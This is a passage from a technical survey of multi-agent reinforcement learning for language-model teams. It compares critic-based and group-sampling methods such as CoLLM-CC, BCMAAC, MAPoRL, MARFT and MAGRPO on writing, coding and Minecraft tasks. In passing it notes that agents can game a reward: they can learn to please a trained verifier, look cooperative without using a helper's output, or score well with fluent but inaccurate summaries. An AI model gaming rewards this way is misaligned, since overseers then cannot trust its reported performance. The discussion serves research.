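Liu and colleagues gave the local critics the same global information as the central critic, although they note that local critics often wouldn't have it. This makes it harder for CoLLM-CC to show an advantage. After the first coding attempt, a local critic's input includes the team's last reward and the test results in its agent's new prompt. The main thing missing is the partner's code.

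CoLLM-DC gives each agent its own local critic, so with two agents it takes more memory than CoLLM-CC, 126.3 gigabytes against 107.4 on the coding task. Each agent's policy and critic could share one model to save memory, since they read the same text. Liu and colleagues leave this for future work and warn that the two training objectives could interfere with each other.

### Results in writing, coding and Minecraft

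Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tasks of one, two and four turns, and averaged the results over five runs. The scores below are percentages. For the Minecraft tasks, StrBuild and HouseBuild, the score is the number of blocks found in both the target and the team's build, divided by the number found in at least one of them.

| Task and measure | Turns | Test items | MAGRPO | CoLLM-DC | CoLLM-CC |
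|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, quality score | 1 | 100 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Paper introductions, quality score | 1 | 100 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| CoopHumanEval, pass rate | 2 | 16 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| StrBuild, overlap | 4 | 2 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| HouseBuild, overlap | 4 | 2 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

In the writing tasks, two copies of Qwen3-1.7B either wrote a short and a longer summary of a post, or expanded a paper's abstract into the two halves of an introduction. The three methods scored within two points of each other. There is little reason to expect a central critic to do better here, because each task has one turn and both agents' prompts contain the same source text. The quality score depends on the relative length of the two texts, their vocabulary and their use of transition words, so a fluent summary that misreports the post could still score well.

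The coding problems come from CoopHumanEval, which Liu and colleagues assembled because many standard problems, such as adding two numbers, are too small to split between agents. The reward includes a deduction if the main function calls the helper but ignores the result, so agents gain somewhat less from only appearing to cooperate. CoLLM-CC beat MAGRPO by 0.9 points. Each of the 16 test problems is worth 6.25 points, so this gap is about a seventh of one problem. The gap between CoLLM-CC and CoLLM-DC is 16.1 points, or more than two and a half problems.

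On this task, CoLLM-CC's advantage over MAGRPO is that it learns faster. It levelled off after about 2,000 steps, while MAGRPO needed about 5,000. In their ICML slides, Liu and colleagues likewise attribute MAGRPO's disadvantage to low sample efficiency.

The full training, however, took 11.1 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip with CoLLM-CC and 4.5 hours with MAGRPO, although CoLLM-CC used slightly fewer samples (8,438 against 9,640). CoLLM-CC also had to train a critic, and it made 2,110 updates to MAGRPO's 603. If a step is one sample and the time is spread evenly across steps, CoLLM-CC levelled off after roughly 2.6 hours and MAGRPO after 2.3. The critic saved samples on this task but apparently no time. It would be more worthwhile if samples were slow or expensive to collect, for example because every attempt had to go through a long test suite.

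CoLLM-DC began to oscillate late in training, at around 4,500 steps. Liu and colleagues blame sparse rewards in coding, where one wrong token can break a program and cause a sudden drop in reward. They also point to non-stationarity, but they don't report an experiment that would isolate its effect, such as freezing one agent while the other learns.

With ten attempts per problem, the CoLLM-CC team solved 86.5% of the problems at least once, MAGRPO's team 85.3%, and an untrained pipeline of the same two models also 85.3%. With a single attempt, the untrained pipeline solved 62.5%. The pipeline has the advantage that one agent can read the other's code. Even so, training seems to have mostly improved reliability on this task, since the untrained models could already solve most of the problems given enough attempts.

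The best evidence for the central critic comes from StrBuild, a task in which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct place blocks to spell out a string such as "ICML". Each model has two materials, and neighbouring blocks should be made of different ones. After every turn, a simulated player gives instructions about the unfinished parts. CoLLM-CC reached an overlap of 68.5%, almost 18 points above MAGRPO and 24 above CoLLM-DC. An untrained parallel team scored 5.9%.

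MAGRPO drew only two samples per history in Minecraft, but its total budget was no smaller than CoLLM-CC's. It made 16 passes over eight training tasks with up to 30 joint samples per task, while CoLLM-CC made 120 passes with up to four, so each used at most 3,840 joint samples. CoLLM-CC learned more from about the same amount of experience. The comparison lacks a baseline that samples a group of complete runs without branching, which would have needed fewer samples over four turns.

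In HouseBuild, the same pair builds a house from a layered plan while spiders attack. The overlap was only 1.8 points higher with CoLLM-CC than with MAGRPO. The difference between CoLLM-CC and CoLLM-DC was much clearer in the players' remaining health, which was 86.4% with CoLLM-CC and 43.8% with CoLLM-DC. Each Minecraft task had only two test items, so one unusually easy or hard building could change these averages a lot.

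Every team in the study had two agents, with models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. Liu and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept and leave larger teams as an open question. They also could not compare a critic with MAGRPO on longer tasks, because MAGRPO's tree would have needed too many samples. Those are the tasks where a critic should help most, according to the argument about sample requirements.

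### Giving the critic beliefs instead of raw text

A critic that takes the joint history as input has the information it needs, but must extract it from a long text. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, from the same research group in October 2026, introduces BCMAAC, a method that does part of this extraction for the critic. It summarises the information each agent has in a short list of numbers, called a belief context, and the critic takes these summaries as input instead of the conversation.

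In one of the test tasks, Bridge Building, two Minecraft agents start on opposite sides of a gap and have four turns to connect them. Some pillars in the gap can support a bridge and others are dangerous decoys, but each agent can see only three cells around it. A program turns what each agent has seen and any messages it has received into a structured record. The record contains a map with 12 layers, such as visible land and pillars known to be safe, and eight numbers, such as the share of turns already used.

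A small recurrent network, the belief encoder, reads this record each turn. It carries its own state forward from turn to turn, so a pillar the agent saw two turns ago can still affect the belief context. The language model writes its response from its history and this context. The critic reads the two agents' belief contexts joined together, and its forecasts enter the TD error as before.

The encoder learns partly from the TD error and partly from labels. After each run, a program looks up facts that were hidden from the agents and records what the encoder should have predicted. In Bridge Building, the task-state labels mark which pillars were safe, and the partner-action labels record whether the other agent placed blocks, scouted, communicated or did nothing. These labels give the encoder something to learn from on every turn, even when most of the reward comes at the end. The web and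 tool tasks also have a label for whether the team was ready to finish. The critic and the labels are used only in training, but each agent keeps its encoder at deployment, where it runs on local information.

Compression can hide differences in value between situations. Suppose one response leads to a situation worth 0.9 and another to a situation worth 0.3, but the encoder gives both situations the same belief context. If they are equally common, the critic values each at 0.6. This forecast is harmless as a baseline, but when it is used as the forecast for the next turn, both responses get the same credit and the better one loses its advantage. Lyu and colleagues found the same bias in critics that read only the true state. The paper proves that the critic loses nothing if the context retains everything that matters for the return, but no theorem guarantees that a trained encoder will retain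 it.

*Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a critic for a team of navigating agents, some of which rely on sound. The critic reads an encoding of the joint history along with beliefs and the true state, and the paper includes a proof that adding the beliefs and state introduces no bias. BCMAAC uses a much simpler input but lacks that guarantee.

### What the belief experiments found

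The six tasks in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* all divide information or abilities between two agents:

- In Resource Gathering, one Minecraft agent can harvest wood and the other stone and iron, and each may see resources only its partner can use.
- In Bridge Building, the agents must share what they learn about the pillars.
- In Cross-Lingual Gathering, one agent searches English passages and the other Chinese ones.
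- In Multi-Source Gathering, one reads text and the other reads rows of a table.
- In Stateful Tool, one agent can inspect a simulated phone and the other can change its settings or send messages.
- In Filesystem Wrangling, one can read files and folders and the other can move, edit or delete them.

All agents start from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The baseline is an actor-critic team in the style of CoLLM-CC, with a critic that reads the raw joint history. The baseline uses the same rewards and number of rollouts as BCMAAC. Scores are success rates, except in the two web gathering tasks, where they measure how well the answer matches the correct one.

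| Task | Test items | Raw-history critic | Partner-action labels only | Task-state labels only | Full BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Gathering | 7 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Bridge Building | 3 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
| Cross-Lingual Gathering | 30 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Multi-Source Gathering | 15 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| Stateful Tool | 15 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
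| Filesystem Wrangling | 13 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

BCMAAC did best on every task, and its largest gain was in Stateful Tool, from 59.2% to 77.5%. There, the agent that sends a message may need a phone number that only its partner can look up and must pass on in an earlier turn. One of the task-state labels records whether the acting agent has the fact it needs, so the encoder is trained directly on the point where the team is most likely to fail. Across five training runs, the scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points for both methods, so the 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs.

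The Bridge Building result, 94.4% against 80.6%, is less certain because the standard deviations are around 10 points and the test set has three maps. Partner-action labels helped more than task-state labels on this task. The researchers suggest that dividing up the construction makes it important to predict the other agent. But the two kinds of label differ by 4.5 points, with standard deviations of 9.8 and 13.6, so that ranking may be noise. Task-state labels did better on the other five tasks. Either kind alone beat the raw-history critic on every task, and combining them always worked best.

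These results suggest that a joint history can contain the right information in a form that a critic doesn't learn to use well. The structured records come from what the agents had seen or heard, yet the critic that read them outperformed one that read the whole conversation. The better critic is also a tiny network, with a hidden layer of 256 units, whereas CoLLM-CC's critics have billions of parameters.

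It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the critic, because BCMAAC changes several things at once. The agents also receive the belief context, both in training and at deployment, so they may make better decisions because they have a useful summary. The labels also add hidden facts that the baseline never learns from. Letting only the critic read the beliefs would separate these effects, and so would training the encoder without labels. The paper's two variants each remove only one set of labels.

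The method also takes more preparation than CoLLM-CC. For each task, someone has to decide what goes into the structured record and write the program that produces the labels. The rewards are detailed too. In Stateful Tool, the team earns 4 points for success and 0.08 for a useful message, and loses 0.75 if it has everything it needs but fails to act. Both methods had these rewards, so they don't explain the difference between the methods. But the designers had set the value of a useful message before either critic began to learn.

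The researchers expect beliefs to help less when agents can see nearly everything or when histories are short, because compression then discards information without saving much reading. A two-turn coding problem nearly fits this description. The case for beliefs is stronger on tasks where a fact from the first turn decides what an agent should do in the fourth, although all six tasks here end by the fourth turn and involve only two agents.

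## The case for value functions over a shared transcript in debate and pipelines

Debaters and pipeline stages read their teammates' work before they respond, so a value function computed from one agent's input already covers most of what the team has written. PPO therefore needs only modest changes. However, an early agent's reward also depends on what its teammates write later, which its value function can't take as input because the transcript covers only the past.

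### Two copies of one model

An early system of this kind is CORY. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolving with the Other You*, copied a language model into two agents. The pioneer answers a question, and the observer reads the question and the pioneer's answer before writing its own. Both receive the sum of the two scores:

$$r_{\text{CORY}} = r(s_0,a_1) + r(s_0,a_2)$$

Here $s_0$ is the question and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two answers. If the pioneer is wrong and the observer is right, both get a reward of 1. The copies swap roles every five training iterations so that neither learns to depend on seeing the other's answer. After training, either copy can work alone, so the aim is to improve a single model rather than build a team.

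Each copy trains with ordinary PPO and has its own value head. The observer's value head takes the pioneer's answer as input, so it can predict the part of the reward that this answer has already determined. The pioneer's value head gets only the question, although half of the pioneer's reward comes from the observer's answer, which has not been written yet.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Ma and colleagues trained a compressed version of Llama-2-7b-chat. With single-agent PPO, the reward peaked after about 50 iterations and then fell, while CORY's reward was higher and more stable. The CORY model solved 18% of the test problems on the first attempt. In another task, GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Both methods earned similar rewards, but PPO moved the model more than twice as far from its original behaviour, until it wrote strings of praise such as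 "marvelous marvelous splendid marvelous". A model twice the size also drifted under PPO, so CORY's extra parameters don't explain its stability.

Ma and colleagues also hid the pioneer's answer from the observer while keeping the summed reward. Rewards became unstable and the models drifted further. Each copy's score now depended partly on an answer it couldn't see, which they compare to adding noise to the reward. This supports letting agents read each other's work, but it doesn't isolate the value function's effect, because the observer also lost a useful hint for its own answer. CORY takes twice the computation of single-agent PPO.

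### A debate scored by a trained verifier

In *MAPORL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained agents to debate over several turns. Each agent first answers a question independently. In each later turn, every agent reads the earlier answers and may revise its own. A majority vote after the last turn decides the team's answer. Most experiments used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

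The rewards come from a verifier, a language model trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. For each GSM8K question, Park and colleagues collected 20 correct and 20 incorrect solutions and trained the verifier to tell them apart. It classified 91% of solutions correctly on GSM8K and 92% on ANLI, a test of whether a statement follows from a passage. Agents can learn to game such a verifier, but it can score every answer in the debate during training, including the early ones.

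Agent $i$'s reward at turn $t$ combines the score of its own answer with the scores of everyone's later answers:

$$R_{t,i}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}}\left(v_{t,i}+\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A}v_{t',j}\right)\right]$$

Here $v_{t,i}$ is the verifier's score, $A$ is the number of agents, $T$ is the last turn and $\gamma$ is the discount. The expectation is over how the rest of the debate goes. Suppose two agents debate for three turns, with $\gamma$ = 1. In the second turn, their answers score 0.3 and 0.8. In the third, their answers score 0.9 and 0.7, an average of 0.8. Their rewards for the second turn are (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55 and (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8.

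The reward is therefore partly personal and partly shared, and in the last turn it is entirely personal. Park and colleagues call it "influence-aware", but it measures what happened after an answer rather than what the answer caused. If a teammate would have corrected its own mistake anyway, the agent gets the same credit as if it had pointed the mistake out.

Park and colleagues use a small game to argue that agents should train together. Suppose that in each of two turns an agent can work alone for 0.5 points or contribute an exploratory idea for 0.3. If both agents contribute in the first turn, each gets 1 point in the second. Working alone in both turns earns 1 point in total. If the partner contributes in the first turn with probability $p$, an agent that also contributes then earns 0.8 + 0.5$p$ in total, which is better than working alone only when $p$ is above 0.4. An agent that trains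 with a fixed, unhelpful partner therefore learns to work alone. With these payoffs, their analysis predicts that two agents that adapt to each other will both contribute. With a smaller bonus for joint effort they may not, for much the same reason that agents miss the best pair of actions in the Climb Game.

### In what sense the critics are central

MAPoRL has a separate value function for each agent and turn, so a three-turn debate between two agents can need six. Each is a small set of extra weights added to a shared base model, under 0.2% of that model's size.

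In the formulas, these value functions are centralised in the information they receive. Each one takes as input the question, all agents' earlier answers and what its own agent has written so far in the current turn, which in an open debate is practically the joint history. But they learn independently, since each belongs to one agent and predicts that agent's own reward. Park and colleagues describe the method as independent PPO.

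MAPoRL's value function is less centralised in the implementation than in the formulas. To simplify training, Park and colleagues cut its input down to the question and the agent's current response, assuming that the response contains whatever matters from earlier answers. That can't be true at the start of a response, when the agent has written nothing. The forecast is then the same whether the team has already agreed on the right answer or is split between two wrong ones. MAPoRL's results are therefore weak evidence for value functions that take a transcript as input, even if they are good evidence for training debaters.

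### What the debaters learned

Park and colleagues trained two agents and tested teams of three. They trained only the second and third turns, so any gain had to come from how agents responded to the discussion. Untrained agents did not improve with more turns, even when they could write responses twice as long. Trained agents did, and the improvement carried over to a different task:

| Training task | Test task | Agents | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
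|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GSM8K | Untrained | 0.677 | 0.688 | 0.640 |
| ANLI | GSM8K | Trained | 0.677 | 0.712 | 0.720 |
| None | ANLI | Untrained | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.468 |
| GSM8K | ANLI | Trained | 0.482 | 0.499 | 0.507 |

On GSM8K, the gap after three turns is 8 points, or about 106 of the 1,319 test questions. Slightly less than half of that gap arose because the untrained team got worse between the first and third turns. The gap on ANLI is about half as large.

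The agents had not simply become better at maths. Without discussion, the untrained model scored 0.609 on GSM8K, the model trained for the second turn scored 0.604 and the one trained for the third turn scored 0.611. Accuracy on ANLI also stayed level.

Park and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to collaborate. But the debate prompts also give each agent the verifier's scores for its own and its teammates' answers, with a note that the scores are generally reliable. An agent could improve by learning to adopt the highest-scoring answer, and this habit would transfer between tasks as easily as any debating skill. The experiments don't include a team that simply picks the highest-scoring answer from the first turn, or one that debates without seeing the scores. Either comparison would help show whether the agents learned to collaborate or to follow the scores.

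Training agents to imitate good debates made them less accurate. Park and colleagues generated 12,800 debates with untrained agents, kept the best 1,280 that ended in a correct answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy dropped to 0.578 in the second turn and 0.525 in the third, about 11 points below the untrained team in both. They acknowledge that imitation might need much more data.

They also tried bonuses for good debating. An agent gets a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for the reverse. The amount is $\alpha_1$ if the majority was right and $\alpha_0$ if it was wrong. Another pair of bonuses rewards influence on the majority, with $\beta_1$ for an agent that was right and $\beta_0$ for one that was wrong but may have said something useful.

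The effects were small or mixed. Setting $\alpha_1$ to 2 increased the net rate of corrections towards a right majority by 9.5%, from 17.6 to 19.2 percentage points. The same setting for $\alpha_0$ improved its target by 2.6%, and for $\beta_1$ it made the result slightly worse. Park and colleagues report a 17.2% improvement from $\beta_0$ and take it as a sign that useful wrong answers help. But the rise was only from 1.51 to 1.77 percentage points, and these figures come from the columns of their table for right cases, not wrong ones. They describe the gain in three-turn debates with all the bonuses switched on as relatively modest.

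### One answer score for a retrieval pipeline

Unlike debaters, agents in a pipeline do different jobs and pass on the results. In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a question-answering pipeline called MMOA-RAG. A rewriter breaks the question into simpler ones, a fixed search tool finds ten Wikipedia passages, a selector chooses the useful ones and a generator writes the answer. One Llama-3-8B-Instruct model plays all three trained roles.

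Every role is rewarded with the F1 score of the final answer, which measures its word overlap with the correct answer. Roles also incur penalties for specific faults. For example, the rewriter loses 0.5 if it writes more than four sub-questions, and the selector loses 1 if it lists a passage twice. Before this joint training, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of each role so that it would start with roughly the right behaviour.

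The algorithm is called MAPPO, but its critic doesn't read the joint history. One value model serves all three roles and reads only what the current role reads: the question for the rewriter, the question and ten passages for the selector, and the question and chosen passages for the generator. Training also treats each response as a separate episode that ends with the final F1 score, so no value estimate connects one stage to the next.

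A value function over the shared transcript protects later agents from other agents' mistakes better than it protects earlier ones. Suppose the value model predicts an F1 score of 0.5 from the question alone. The rewriter's sub-questions turn up excellent passages, and the prediction rises to 0.8 before the generator acts. The generator then misreads the passages, and its answer scores 0.2. The generator's advantage is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is fair. The rewriter's is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, although it did its job well. If the passages had been poor, the prediction before the generator's turn would have been lower, and the generator would have avoided most of the penalty.

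Joint training still improved the answers. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Question set | Pipeline before joint training | Best competing method | MMOA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.69 | 46.49 | 48.29 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 42.97 | 44.51 | 46.40 |
| AmbigQA | 46.71 | 45.92 | 48.59 |

The gains from joint training are larger on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. On AmbigQA, the pipeline was already ahead of its competitors before joint training, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the lead. When Chen and colleagues tried two other search tools in place of the original, without retraining, the lead over the best competitor shrank to between 0.3 and 1.4 points.

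Training all three roles worked best, but leaving the selector untrained did the least harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned to ignore unhelpful passages by itself. A pipeline trained without a selector scored 47.94 on HotpotQA, only 0.35 below the full version, so the selector there comes close to being a lazy agent.

### Dividing credit along a chain

The rewriter's problem has a solution in theory, which Liao, Wen and colleagues (2025) adapted to language models in *MARFT*. They describe a team as a flexible Markov game, or Flex-MG. Its main addition to the usual formal setting is a dependency function $D(a^i,a^j)$, which is 1 if agent $j$ needs agent $i$'s output before it can act and 0 otherwise. If a solver works from a planner's output, $D$ is 1 from planner to solver and 0 in the other direction. The dependencies can change from turn to turn, for instance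 when a coordinating agent redirects the work. If they are all 0, the agents act independently. The training method covers only agents that act one after another, and Liao and colleagues leave parallel work for later.

For such a chain, they rely on the multi-agent advantage decomposition theorem, which Kuba and colleagues had proved in their work on variance:

$$A(s,a^{1:n})=\sum_{m=1}^{n}A(s,a^{1:m-1},a^m)$$

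The left side is the advantage of the whole team's responses. Each term on the right is the change in expected return when agent $m$ responds, given what the agents before it have written. The intermediate forecasts cancel in the sum. In the retrieval example (leaving out the selector), the forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after the rewriter responds, and the final score is 0.2. The rewriter now gets +0.3 and the generator −0.6, which add up to the team's −0.3.

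This divides credit more precisely than CoLLM-CC's single TD error per turn, but the division depends on the order in which the agents choose. In the Morning Game, the average payoff is 1 when both agents choose at random. If one agent first picks cereal, the expected payoff rises to 1.5, and when the other then picks milk, it rises to 3, so cereal gets +0.5 and milk gets +1.5. If milk comes first, the credits are reversed. A pipeline has a natural order, so this may do little harm there, but the credit still doesn't measure each agent's contribution independently of its position.

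MARFT has two versions. The response-level version treats each complete response as one action, but its published objective contains only one advantage estimate per turn for all agents, so it doesn't divide the advantage among them as the theorem allows. The token-level version comes closer because it forecasts the return after every token and continues from one agent's last token to the next agent's first. The TD errors over an agent's response then add up to the change in the forecast that the response produced. Liao and colleagues apply no discount between tokens, because even a small one would favour short answers. At 0.99 per token, a reward 200 tokens later would keep only 13% of its value.

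Liao and colleagues also propose updating the agents in sequence, changing one policy per training epoch while the others stay fixed, which can reduce non-stationarity. Sequential updates are guaranteed never to make the team worse if the size of each update is strictly limited, but as they point out, this guarantee doesn't carry over to clipped PPO.

They tested MARFT on teams of two to four agents, beginning with a planner and a solver and then adding a verifier (here an agent that checks the work) and a reflector. The agents were small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion parameters for maths and 3 billion for coding. All agents in a MARFT team used one centralised critic. In the comparison system, independent PPO, every agent had its own policy and critic. These are some of the scores for teams of two:

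| Benchmark | Untrained | Independent PPO | MARFT, shared weights | MARFT, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 43.20 | 49.48 | 52.00 | 51.20 |
| OlympiadBench | 16.08 | 18.31 | 21.22 | 20.33 |
| DeepScaleR | 20.15 | 22.46 | 23.31 | 22.79 |
| DeepCoder | 45.28 | 46.95 | 52.68 | 50.02 |

Both forms of MARFT beat independent PPO in all 24 combinations of eight benchmarks and three team sizes. This is weaker evidence than 24 independent comparisons would be, because the results come from only six trained teams per method, one for maths and one for coding at each team size. Each score is an average over five samples from the same trained team, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. Liao and colleagues don't report the spread of the five samples either.

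The central critic's contribution is also unclear, because MARFT differs from independent PPO in both its critic and its training objective, and no experiment changes only one of these. When agents write in sequence and read what came before, the correct values for local and joint critics should be nearly the same. A central critic could still learn those values faster, since one model trains on every agent's data, but this has not been tested.

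Adding agents did not reliably help. MARFT with shared weights scored 52.00 on MATH500 with two agents, 50.00 with three and 50.60 with four. The role descriptions that distinguish a planner from a solver also seemed to hurt training. When Liao and colleagues replaced them with generic prompts on DeepScaleR, the training reward was higher for most of the run in all six comparisons. They suspect that general-purpose models must use some of their training to learn a narrow role.

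### A broader proposal with little evidence behind it

*Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, December 2025) extends the idea to whole writing and coding workflows. During training, a central critic reads the full transcript and any tool logs. At deployment, each agent sees only its part of the document or code, its own notes and a short running summary of the team's decisions. The reward combines quality, speed and compliance with rules, and penalises redundant messages.

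Qiu and colleagues call their training method GRPO, but their description doesn't match it. They describe comparing the outcome with what the team would have achieved without one agent's latest move, which is closer to COMA's baseline than to GRPO's comparison within a group of samples. They give no formula for this comparison or procedure for estimating it, and they don't explain how it works with the critic.

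In the reported results, the trained team passed 74.6% of unit tests on 120 coding problems, compared with 68.1% for a team built with AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, and 61.3% for a single model. On 150 writing tasks, it scored 98.7% for structure and style, compared with 94.2% for the AutoGen team and 90.1% for the single model. It also worked three times as fast as the single model.

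These figures are not enough to support the claims about centralised training. Qiu and colleagues don't name the base model, state how long they trained it or explain how they kept training and test tasks apart. They don't report training the single model on the same tasks, so the gains could come from training in general. The reward also included speed and brevity, which gave the trained team an advantage on those measures. The writing score fell to 96.9% without the group baseline and to 94.0% with purely local rewards, which is some evidence for a joint reward. But none of the experiments removes the critic, so none directly supports their statement that centralised training "is the right fit" for such teams.

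## The case for dropping the critic and comparing sampled team runs

Qiu and colleagues never tested their design without its critic, but many other researchers train teams without one. For single agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as "rapidly becoming the standard", partly because it doesn't need a second large model.

A critic for language-model agents is usually a language model itself. At 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state, a critic with 8 billion parameters needs about 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as an agent of the same size. Its value head is also untrained at first, so its early predictions are unrelated to the reward, yet the trainer already uses them to update the agents.

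If the trainer can repeat a task, it can run the team several times and use the average score as the baseline. This average is a rough estimate of the team's expected score, with a standard error of 0.25 for four pass-or-fail runs when the true success rate is 50%. But it is right on average from the first training step and remains so as the agents change.

### How MAGRPO turns four runs into an update

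Liu and colleagues published MAGRPO at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026. They argued that centralised value models scale poorly to the enormous range of possible prompts and responses, although they later built such a model for CoLLM-CC. MAGRPO works as follows:

1. The trainer draws a task and gives each agent its own prompt.
2. Each agent writes $G$ responses. The agents' first responses together form the first joint response, their second responses form the second, and so on.
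3. A program or reward model scores each joint response. If the task has more turns, the agents get new prompts and continue.
4. For each run $g$, the trainer adds up the team's rewards from turn $t$ onwards to get the return $R_t^{(g)}$, and subtracts the group's average.
5. Every agent uses the resulting advantage to update its own policy.

$$\hat A_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_t^{(j)}, \qquad J(\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\hat A_t^{(g)}\log \pi_{\theta_i}\big(a_{i,t}^{(g)}\mid h_{i,t}^{(g)}\big)\right]$$

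Unlike GRPO, MAGRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also needs no clipping, because the trainer uses each batch only once, and it has no penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose the coding team makes four attempts at a problem, with these results:

| Run | Helper's code | Main function | Return | Advantage for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Useful | Calls the helper correctly | 1.0 | +0.5 |
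| 2 | Empty | Solves the problem alone | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 3 | Useful, same as in run 1 | Misuses the helper | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | Faulty | Relies on the helper | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The average return is 0.5. Dividing each advantage by the number of runs gives the main agent's four responses weights of +0.125, +0.075, −0.075 and −0.125. The helper wrote the same useful code in runs 1 and 3, so that code gets +0.125 − 0.075 = +0.05. Its empty function gets +0.075. This batch therefore reinforces the empty function more strongly than the useful code. If useful code raises the score, more runs will reverse that ranking, but four runs can easily produce the wrong one.

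### What the trained teams learned

On the two writing tasks, Liu and colleagues report quality scores of 94.5% for Reddit summaries and 93.1% for paper introductions, averaged over ten training runs. The same pair of models scored 23.2% and 59.6% without training. A single untrained Qwen3-4B scored 36.7% and 44.9%, and took about three times as long to respond. Most of the improvement in the summaries came from meeting targets for the lengths of the two texts and the ratio between them. None of the baselines had been trained to meet these targets, so the result mainly shows that MAGRPO can optimise a joint score.

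Coding is a harder test because a program either passes a unit test or doesn't. The table gives the percentage of tests passed on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems, and on CoopHumanEval.

| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B model, untrained | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| One 7B model, trained with GRPO | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two 3B models, untrained, in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
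| Two 3B models, untrained, main agent reads the helper's code | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

With one turn, training improved the parallel team by 19 points on HumanEval and by 31 on CoopHumanEval, whose problems are easier to divide. The multi-turn team scored highest, but it received error reports that the single models did not.

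The agents learned several ways to share the work. In some programs, the helper solved the core of the problem and the main function added a backup. In others, the main function split the problem and gave the helper one part, which was more efficient but led to more errors. Liu and colleagues found that the main agent usually settled into the more cautious roles.

### When the runs stop being comparable

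At the start of a task, all four runs have the same prompts, so comparing their returns is fair. By the second turn, each run has its own history. In the version of the MAGRPO algorithm that Liu and colleagues published at AAAI, each run continues from its own history, and the group average covers all four.

Suppose the team averages 0.9 after a good first draft in one run and 0.3 after a bad first draft in another. The baseline for both runs is 0.6. A weak revision of the good draft that scores 0.8 gets an advantage of +0.2, while an excellent repair of the bad draft that scores 0.5 gets −0.1.

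*Stronger-MAS* blames this problem for several cases in which ordinary GRPO made a team worse. With Qwen3-8B, for example, the score on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, fell from 17.6% to 10.3% after training. Mixing histories does make the advantages wrong for each history, which the researchers describe as bias. But subtracting the average doesn't bias the update in the long run, because a response in one run can't affect the returns of the others. The mixing adds noise, which can be just as harmful in a short training run.

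If the trainer compares only responses to identical prompts, independent runs leave it with groups of one after the first turn, because their histories differ. The reward in a group of one equals the group's average, so subtracting the average leaves zero and the agents learn nothing from those turns. Sampling several continuations from every history solves this by turning the runs into a tree. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) trains a controller on such a tree, but the number of model calls grows exponentially with the number of turns.

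### Fair groups for one agent at one turn

AT-GRPO, the method in *Stronger-MAS*, compares candidates fairly without growing a full tree. At each turn, an agent writes $K$ candidate responses to the same prompt. The trainer scores them immediately, computes their advantages within that group, and continues only from the candidate with the highest score. The next agent does the same. With two agents, four turns and four candidates per agent per turn, this takes 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 calls. The agents act one after the other, so continuing from every candidate would branch eight times and take 4 + 4² + … + 4⁸ = 87,380 calls.

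The drawback is that the score reflects only what the trainer can measure at that moment, so a message that helps two turns later gets no credit for that later benefit. AT-GRPO therefore depends on good immediate rewards, and it adds a local reward for each role to the team reward. In coding, a program gets points for passing reference tests, and the tester gets points if a known correct program passes the tests the tester wrote.

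These are the results for Qwen3-8B, as percentages:

| Task | Untrained team | Ordinary GRPO | AT-GRPO, shared weights | AT-GRPO, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path, route finding on a grid | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| CodeContests | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
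| OlympiadBench | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

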